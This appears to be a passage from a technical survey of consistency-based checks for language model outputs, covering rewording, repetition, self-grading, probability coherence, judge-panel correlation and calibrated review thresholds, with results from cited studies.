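Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of guarantee in a study of email filters. They score n harmless examples in advance and rank each new item among them:

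p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The filter flags a new item if p is at most the chosen limit. With 19 examples and a limit of 5%, it flags the item only if the item scores higher than all 19. If the item is harmless and exchangeable with the examples, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the classifier's scores are inaccurate.

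The limit on false alarms depends on the new item resembling the examples. If a language model writes the rewordings in a more polite or formal style than real users do, a user's harmless prompt might systematically score higher than its rewordings, and the false-alarm rate could exceed the limit. Bista and colleagues bound this effect for their filter. If the distribution of harmless emails shifts by ε after calibration, the limit rises from α to α + ε.

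The guarantee does not cover how many attacks the classifier detects. In Punjabi's audit, calibration reduced the false alarm rate to 11–23%, but it also reduced the detection rate for known jailbreaks from 36–100% to 10–42%. After calibration, four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of jailbreaks, about the rate at which they flagged harmless prompts, so their alarms were almost uninformative. Llama Guard 4 retained the highest detection rate, 42%, which Punjabi interprets as a sign that it had learned to rely on more than the wording.

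The loss in detection can be much smaller when a classifier separates the two groups well. After the same kind of calibration with a limit of 1%, a BERT model trained to recognize unwanted emails still detected 99.5% of them, compared with 99.6% before, and its false-alarm rate was 0.6%. GPT-4o had no such training and gave only ten distinct scores, which left few possible thresholds. Its detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

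Some monitors are less sensitive to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording English text changed the verdicts of models that monitor agents by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a placebo change did.

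## Rewording, repeating and checking probabilities

An order test only works on input with parts that can be rearranged. A question such as "In which year did the bridge open?" has no such parts, but a tester can still check the answer without an answer key. The tester can reword the question, send it again unchanged, have the model grade its own answer, or ask for several probabilities that should be consistent with one another.

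### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave every version to 13 models. They switched off randomness so that only the wording varied. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but grades on individual questions were much less stable. The grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings on up to 23% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. In up to 47% of the sets of rewordings, at least two versions received different grades.

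Small models had the highest rates of conflicting grades. The grades for GPT-4.1's answers conflicted on 8% of the sets from the harder mathematics benchmark, 15% from the easier one and 30% from SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions. SimpleQA had a third possible grade, "not attempted", so a conflict there doesn't always involve a correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its grades conflicted on 47% of the sets. In most of those cases, it must have given a wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another.

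Conflicting answers to two wordings prove an error only if the wordings ask for exactly the same thing, which is harder to establish for rewordings than for reorderings. A program can confirm that two prompts contain the same passages by sorting and comparing them, though the tester still has to decide whether the order matters. No such mechanical check exists for rewordings. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write them and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each version asked for the same information, and a second model checked that the two versions implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

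The more rewordings each question has, the more likely it is that at least one changes the meaning. If 4% of rewordings do so and each question has five, about 18% of the sets will contain at least one faulty version (1 − 0.96⁵). A faulty version doesn't always change the grade, and a stricter check with several judges left the study's conclusions unchanged. Even so, one conflict between wordings is weaker evidence of an error than one flip in an order test. It also costs more, since the tester pays for writing and checking each rewording as well as for the extra answer.

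Rewording can't expose a mistake that the model makes in every version. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates such mistakes from those that disappear under an equivalent wording, and treats the second kind as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge. Faghih and colleagues tried to use that knowledge by having seven models reword each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the models gave more correct answers, but for five of those six, wrong answers increased by more. GPT-3.5 went from 9% to 12% correct and from 40% to 68% wrong. The models were mostly attempting more questions, so counting only correct answers makes the method look better than it is.

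### Repeating the question

So far, same-order repeats have been a control for chance, but they can also be used alone as a check. The prompt doesn't change, so the model certainly gets the same question each time. If two runs give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Two well-known methods build on this. In *self-consistency*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model solves a problem many times and returns its most frequent answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how much the answers disagree. It groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and calculates

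semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero.

Both methods assume that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, using eight data sets for question answering, summarization and writing database queries. They found that correct answers tended to resemble a model's other answers more than incorrect ones did. But Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only *confabulations*, by which they mean arbitrary wrong answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* instead uses that word for errors that recur under every wording.

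Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time, because identical answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that four models repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. Larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer repeated ones. Checking with a different model may help, because repeated errors seldom coincide. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

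Results for newer models are no better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven benchmarks and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. For 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the benchmark, the sampled answers all fell into one meaning group, so the entropy was zero. A score based on the probabilities of individual words did better on all seven benchmarks, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81. This score needs no labeled training examples, but someone still has to choose the alarm threshold.

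Reasoning before answering may be one reason wrong answers repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model unchanged. For the 8B model on a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51%. The chance rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning also made errors less common, so it still helped overall, but the remaining errors were harder to find by repeating the question.

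Voting still helps, though less than it did when models were weaker. On the same mathematics problems, taking eight samples instead of one closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, with or without reasoning. For a model that is already 95% accurate, that is a gain of about one percentage point for eight times the compute. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to more confident answers, in 280 combinations of model, benchmark and method, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

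*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) suggests reserving voting for difficult problems, but these are also the problems on which voting can do harm. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a certain wrong answer 50% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. According to Althoubi's summary of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of a set of graduate-level science questions for the two models tested. None of three signals that take little compute could identify the questions on which to avoid voting.

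High agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 per question in each run. On the same kind of science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options, which stays the same when a question is repeated. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

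### Perfectly repeatable, and wrong

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 could select genes from a table of gene activity statistics, following stated rules. Standard statistical software supplied the reference answers. Each model did every task ten times and made identical or nearly identical selections each time.

The table shows how closely these selections matched the reference. The score is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no genes in common.

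| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes that pass a strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes that pass only a looser threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For two lists of 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means that they share five. GPT-5.2 chose the same borderline genes on all ten runs, so repeating the task did not reveal that most of them were wrong. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table. This and its zeros on all three tasks suggest that it may not have been working from the table, in which case its scores reveal little about its statistical reasoning. A simple program that looked up each identifier in the table would have caught the problem on the first run.

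Riasat also compared two wordings of one ranking task. Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes out of 20, an overlap score of 0.08. This low score doesn't prove an error. One wording emphasized statistical significance and the other effect size, so a careful analyst might also have produced different lists.

### Asking a model to grade its own work

Another check keeps the subject fixed and changes the model's task. The model first produces something with a certain property, then judges in a separate call whether the output has that property. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) built 12 such tests and applied them to ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the new question.

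The models averaged 0.40 on that test, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid. A disagreement proves that the model made a mistake either in producing the item or in judging it. The check takes only two calls, but it misses any misunderstanding that affects both steps. A model that approves all its own work will also pass many of the tests.

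Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency scores with how often each model repeated known medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical knowledge. The evidence is limited because it comes from ten models and weakens considerably without one of the 12 tests. Individual models also did not make more mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between models on self-consistency alone.

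### Judging a model that may be better than its judges

Some systems, such as the chess engine Leela, perform better than anyone who could grade them. Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in Leela's ratings by rotating and mirroring 200,000 positions in ways that didn't change the game. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions can be falsely reassuring.

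The same approach works for forecasts, which nobody can grade until the event happens. For example, a world record can't get worse over time, but GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one.

### Turning a contradiction into a loss

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and, when asked separately, gives its negation a 60% chance. The forecaster should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

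Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a version of this guaranteed loss to measure inconsistency. In their version, the bettor may move each of the forecaster's probabilities to a new value and earns the logarithm of new/old for whichever outcome occurs. If p is the probability of the event and q that of its negation, the most the bettor can be sure of winning is

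loss = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the bettor moves the event to about 45% and its negation to about 55%, and wins about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.10, but the bettor wins 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because the forecaster has given the negation a 1% chance in one answer and an implied 11% chance in the other.

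A guaranteed loss proves an error only if the second question is a true negation of the first. GPT-4o wrote the related questions and a language model then screened them, so this check has the same weakness as rewording.

### Does inconsistency predict forecasting errors?

Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules on forecasters built from eight 2024 models, using questions taken from prediction markets and others generated from news articles. They compared inconsistency with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation between inconsistency and Brier score means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

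| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on the knowledge test MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The negation rule was a poor guide to accuracy, since on the news questions the less consistent forecasters were somewhat more accurate. The conditional rule was a much better guide. It requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability that both happen. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That may be part of why the conditional rule tracks accuracy more closely.

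Contradictions can help identify a weak forecaster, but consistency across all ten rules predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test did. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

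Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed often, with a loss above 0.01 on 58% of the negation pairs from prediction markets and 52% of those from the news. Checking each pair requires two forecasts, and checking the conditional rule requires three. None of these rules can detect inaccurate probabilities that are consistent with each other.

### Changes of mind that can be predicted

Probabilities should also be consistent with one another over time. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow, without knowing what tomorrow's evidence will be, should already be more confident today. Falck and colleagues tested this requirement, called the martingale property, on simulated data. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's written reasoning.

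They had GPT-4o read the reasoning and rate the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means the model tends to move further toward the side it already favored. If M is 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 will change by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

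The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values from a Reddit forum and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

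On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. The researchers could not show the same link for the papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

A positive score can come from sound reasoning as well as stubborn reasoning, because sound reasoning will tend to push a model's first guesses further in the same direction if they are too cautious. The score also describes a whole set of questions, so it can't identify a wrong answer the way a flip can. A model that never changed its first guesses would score exactly zero, however wrong they were.

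### The checks compared

The costs in the table are for one item, except for the Martingale Score, which needs a large set of questions.

| Check | What changes | Cost | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | Order of the same material | One call per order | Verdicts that depend on position | Errors that recur in every order, such as a preference for longer answers |
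| Rewording | Wording, but not meaning | One call per wording, plus writing and checking it | Answers that depend on phrasing | False beliefs that survive every wording |
| Repetition | Only the model's random choices | One call per sample, often 8 to 50 | Guesses and close calls | Any settled error, including a settled position bias |
| Grading its own work | The task, from producing to judging | Two calls | Rules that the model applies differently in the two tasks | Misunderstandings common to both tasks, and automatic approval |
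| Probability coherence | The question, in a logically related way | Two or more forecasts | Probabilities that can't all be right | Forecasts that fit together but are wrong |
| Martingale Score | The stage of the reasoning | One rated chain of reasoning for each of many questions | A general drift toward the starting view | Individual wrong answers, and beliefs that never change |

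## Choosing which verdicts a person should review

People can usually check only a fraction of a model's verdicts, so a team needs a score that puts the riskiest ones first. A flip can serve as a coarse score. On JEV's multiple-choice questions, flips ranked errors less well than the model's own top probability, and under the null model, unstable answers would often be wrong even if order had no effect. Many teams instead ask several LLM judges and send only the split votes to a person, but this misses errors that all the judges share.

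### Errors that a whole panel shares

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine model judges from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority choice of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, so a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

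A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, then

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kohli's panel, the correlation r was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide no more information than 1/r, or about 2.6, independent judges.

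The errors of more accurate judges can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They all read each pair in the same order, so a shared position bias may have caused some of these errors. Swapping the answers could expose those, but not errors caused by a false belief or a preference for a certain style.

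*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) shows that reversing the order of the answers can do little to correct a preference that the judges share. The study used the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 open models matched the human label 48.3% of the time in a single order and 45.6% after averaging over both orders. Averaging removed a position bias that had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer answers. A probe trained on the same models' internal activity was right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The internal activity therefore contained some of the information needed to judge correctly, but extracting it requires human labels and access to that activity.

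### A risk score for panel verdicts

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find a panel's risky verdicts without any labels. Their method, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), starts from the probability each judge gives to answer A being better than answer B. Where possible, the judges also read the pair under changed conditions, such as with the answers swapped or with stricter grading instructions. A statistical model then splits each probability into parts:

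log-odds of A = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows that preference, and b_j is the judge's general lean toward A. The panel's average shift under condition c is δ_c, and κ_jc is how far judge j departs from that average. Both are zero in the original condition. For each judge, the model uses the other judges' answers on the item to predict a probability, p̂, for the original condition.

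SCUR computes three signals from these predictions. *Uncertainty* is the entropy of the average prediction:

U = H(mean of p̂), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

*Mismatch* compares each judge's own probability, p, with the prediction from the other judges:

C = −mean over judges of [p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

If a judge gives A 95%, that judge contributes 0.20 when the others also predict 95% and 1.16 when they predict 30%.

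*Sensitivity* is how far the predictions would move under the changed conditions. If η is the predicted log-odds in the original condition and σ converts log-odds into a probability, then

S = mean over judges and conditions of |σ(η + δ_c) − σ(η)|

A second version measures the further movement due to κ_jc, and SCUR uses whichever version is more unusual for the item. It converts each signal into a percentile, z, among unlabeled reference items, and combines the three:

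SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

On one LLMBar item, the panel voted three to two for the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, so the score was 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3), or 0.79.

### How well the score ranks errors

Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with four simpler scores: the entropy of the votes, the entropy of the panel's average probability, the judges' average individual uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains after modeling each judge's typical mistakes. The table gives the best of these four for each benchmark and measure. The "safest half" is the 50% of verdicts with the lowest risk scores.

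| Benchmark | Panel error rate | AUROC, best simple score | AUROC, SCUR | Errors in safest half, best simple score | Errors in safest half, SCUR | Sensitivity available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.674 | 0.696 | 22.2% | 19.5% | yes |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.728 | 0.732 | 8.1% | 7.9% | no |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.787 | 0.794 | 7.9% | 6.2% | no |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.640 | 0.654 | 26.5% | 23.8% | yes |
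| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.603 | 0.632 | 17.0% | 16.0% | yes |

SCUR performed best in every comparison, but by small margins. On LLMBar and LLMEval², which had only 83 and 40 test items, the AUROC varied between random splits of the data by more than SCUR's lead. Even in the half of the Chatbot Arena verdicts ranked safest, almost one in five disagreed with the human choice, though some of those disagreements may be matters of taste.

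The advantage was clearer for errors on which the judges agreed. Ba and colleagues compared only items on which each judge had voted the same way, so that counting votes could not help. On these items, SCUR had an average AUROC of 0.693, against 0.621 for the best simple score. Among Chatbot Arena pairs where the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, the figures were 0.676 and 0.596. On LLMBar, SCUR's AUROC for these confident verdicts was 0.539, close to guessing, and LLMEval² had only three to five confident errors in each split.

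These results don't show how much sensitivity contributes. The data for HaluEval and MMLU covered only the original condition, so SCUR used only the other two signals there. For the remaining three benchmarks, Ba and colleagues report no version of the score without sensitivity. SCUR's AUROC margins were larger on those three (0.014 to 0.029) than on the other two (0.004 and 0.007), but the extra readings it used may explain the difference. SCUR used two readings per judge on Chatbot Arena and six on LLMBar and LLMEval², while the simple scores used only the original condition. Extra readings can improve the estimate of the panel's preference, and with it the uncertainty signal, even if sensitivity adds nothing.

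### Average shifts instead of observed flips

The formula for S does not include whether the judges changed their verdicts on the item. The shifts δ_c and κ_jc are averages from other items, and SCUR applies them to this item's estimated preference.

Suppose every judge gives A log-odds of 1 (73%) on one pair, whichever answer comes first. On another pair, every judge gives A log-odds of 3 (95%) when A comes first and −1 (27%) when it comes second, so every verdict flips with the order. SCUR subtracts the panel's usual shifts and averages over the conditions, so it estimates the same preference for both pairs and gives them the same U and S. The second pair gets a lower C, because the judges' 95% in the original order fits well with an estimate that favors A, and SCUR would therefore rank it as safer than the first pair.

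An observed flip counts indirectly, because it pulls the estimated preference toward an even split, which raises U and usually S too. If the judges had given A log-odds of 3 in both orders, the estimated preference would have been stronger.

How far S repeats U depends on the size of the shifts. For small shifts,

S ≈ |δ_c| × p̂(1 − p̂)

which, like the entropy, is largest at 50% and falls toward zero as the panel becomes more certain. For large shifts, the direction also matters. Suppose the panel favors the first slot so strongly that showing A second lowers its log-odds by 2. A pair with 73% for A would drop to 27%, a change of 46 points, while a pair with 27% for A would drop to 5%, a change of 22 points. The two pairs are equally uncertain, but the panel's usual bias could have decided only the one with 73%. In such cases S adds a correction for a known bias, which is useful but is not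 a test of the item itself.

In one Chatbot Arena example, all 17 judges preferred the answer that the human had rejected. The pair was at the 65th percentile for uncertainty, the 48th for mismatch and the very top for sensitivity, giving a risk score of 0.967. Ba and colleagues describe the verdict as unstable across conditions. But the score shows only that average shifts, whether the whole panel's or individual judges', would have moved the predictions unusually far. It doesn't establish that any judge changed its vote on that pair.

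### Errors among answers that never changed

Counting the changes observed on each item avoids this problem, but it can fail in another way. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked vision models about 48 spatial claims, such as whether a cup is left of a bowl. Each claim came with one photograph where it was true and one where it was false. To check an answer, they asked the question three more times, each time adding a hint that restated it as labeled fields (subject, relation and reference object) in a different order. The risk score was the number of these three answers that differed from the original.

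Qwen3-VL-8B gave 18 wrong answers out of 96, and 17 of those errors were among the 93 answers that never changed. The AUROC was 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.58, so the check was nearly useless for this model on these images.

Eighteen errors are too few to support a wider conclusion. If they were independent draws from a larger set, catching one of 18 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 0.1% to 27%. Only three answers changed, too few to estimate with any precision how often a changed answer is wrong. The test also added a hint that the original question lacked, so it was not a pure reordering. The hint itself could change an answer, and a hint that repeats the question may leave most answers unchanged.

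For the other models tested on the same photographs, the AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2, 0.60 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues also tried checks that reworded the question and switched the answer letters. These caught 6 of Qwen3's 18 errors and had an AUROC of 0.63, but for the two GPT models they did no better than the reordered hints. The intervals were too wide to establish which kind of check is best for any of these models.

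### Flips, probabilities and stated confidence

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is a larger comparison of ways to decide when to trust an LLM judge. It tested four open models from 2024 on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. One signal, a plain order test, counts a verdict as confident if it is the same in both orders. Another averages the judge's probability for A over the two orders and takes the entropy of that average. If a judge gives A 90% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65% and the entropy is 0.65. If it gives A 90% both times, the entropy is 0.33.

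The table averages the AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Signal | Calls per pair | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen verdict | 1 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Confidence stated by the judge | 1 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 2 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 2 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.82 |

The averaged probability did better than the flip, the other signal that takes two calls, in all 12 combinations. A flip is recorded the same way whether the probability changes from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%, and 51% in both orders counts as full agreement. The averaged probability keeps more of the information in the two probabilities.

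The plain order test also did worse than the probability from a single call in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other, despite using twice as many calls. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two-call signals apply to the verdict averaged over both orders, which sometimes differs from the single-call verdict. Still, a developer with access to the probabilities has little reason to use flips alone to flag verdicts for review. The exception was JudgeBench, a harder benchmark tested separately with two of the models. All the signals were weak there, but agreement between orders (0.589 and 0.581) did slightly better than the single-call probability (0.559 and 0.575).

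Stated confidence was no better than guessing for these judges, but that doesn't hold for every model. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), three reasoning models answered each psychology question twice. Their average stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for agreement between the two answers and 0.76 for a combination of both. The study didn't reorder anything, so it doesn't show how flips would have compared.

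Probabilities can mislead if a tester reads them at the wrong point in the reply. A common shortcut compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice at that point returned whichever answer came first in the prompt, which exaggerated position bias. SCOPE may have a similar problem, because it reads the first token even though its prompt specifies a verdict inside double square brackets.

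*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, the verdict token's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was. By the time the judge writes the verdict, its reasoning has already determined it. An order test needs only the verdicts, so it is more useful for these judges and for commercial models that don't disclose probabilities.

### Accepting verdicts within an error limit

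A ranking doesn't tell a team where to stop reviewing. SCOPE sets the cutoff with a calibration set of pairs that people have labeled. If α is the highest acceptable error rate, the method accepts as many verdicts as possible, starting with the least uncertain, while

(errors among accepted + 1) / accepted ≤ α

With an error limit of 10%, the method could accept 10 calibration verdicts with no errors or 60 with five. It then applies the same cutoff to new pairs and leaves the rest for a person to review. Unlike the answer-or-abstain rule for evidence passages, it needs labels only for the calibration set, not for each new item.

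With a 10% limit, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% on the three main benchmarks. The share of verdicts left for people to review varied widely. On MT-Bench, the method accepted 25% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and 54% from Llama-3.1-70B. On RewardBench, it accepted between 59% and 98%, but on JudgeBench it accepted only 2% from Qwen2.5-7B and 11% from Qwen2.5-14B.

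Badshah and colleagues claim a mathematical guarantee that the limit holds however good the judge is, provided that the new pairs are exchangeable with the calibration pairs. But their proof wrongly treats a new pair as exchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the method has fitted the cutoff to the calibration pairs alone. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its uncertainty score is pure noise. In about 11% of calibration sets (0.8¹⁰), the ten verdicts with the lowest scores will all be right by luck. The method will then accept new verdicts, 20% of which will be wrong. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the 10% limit for every judge, and the limit is only an experimental result for scores that carry real information.

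Even a correct proof would not cover a cutoff calibrated on one dataset and used on another. When the researchers calibrated on RewardBench and applied the cutoff to the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, between 15% and 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. When they calibrated on the harder sets and tested on RewardBench, the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%, but people had to review more verdicts than necessary.

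A later system by the same researchers, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), uses a stricter statistical bound. For a cutoff fixed in advance, it needs at least 29 accepted calibration verdicts without an error, instead of 10, to support a 10% error limit with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of many cutoffs weakens this guarantee too, so the researchers also report a version that corrects for the number tried.

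The system judges whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web and judges the answer again using the results. A person reviews only the cases that remain uncertain. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the answers to trivia questions without a search. Search results can correct a factual error that the judge would repeat in every order, but the system searches only when the judge is uncertain, so confident errors still pass without review.

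## Averaging over orders and training models to ignore order

Developers can flag verdicts that depend on order, but they can also try to stop order from affecting them. They can run the model on the material in several orders and have a program average the replies, or they can train or redesign the model so that one reading is enough. Both methods can raise accuracy, but if a model's verdicts no longer change with order, reordering the input can't reveal which ones are wrong.

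### Seven orders of the same answers

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested averaging on judges that read four answers to a question and pick the most factually reliable one. Their method, PCFJudge, shows the judge the same four answers in seven orders. Each time, the judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 and notes whether it is suitably cautious. The program then computes for each answer

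consensus = 0.50 × average score + 0.25 × average rank + 0.20 × share of first places + 0.05 × share of readings marked cautious

with every term on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 items from the benchmark RewardBench 2, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.33% to 89.67%. GPT-5.4 corrected 21 choices and spoiled 5. Claude corrected 17 and spoiled 7, a split that chance could still explain (p = 0.064).

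The final scores pool three rounds of seven orders, so each item takes 21 calls instead of one. The researchers also compared a single round with seven calls in the original order.

| Calls per item | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| Seven, all in the same order | 86.00% | 86.67% |
| Seven, in seven orders | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| 21, in seven orders three times each | 91.33% | 89.67% |

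With the number of calls held at seven, varying the order added 3.33 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.33 for Claude. Pooling the three rounds added the remaining gain of about two points, but without a control that uses 21 calls in the same order, we can't tell how much of that gain depends on varying the order. The exact weights in the formula matter little, since counting first places alone gave 89.00% and 88.33%.

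Averaging verdicts over several orders strengthens whichever answer the judge already prefers, as do gates that act only when several orders agree. Averaging therefore helps only where that answer is usually right.

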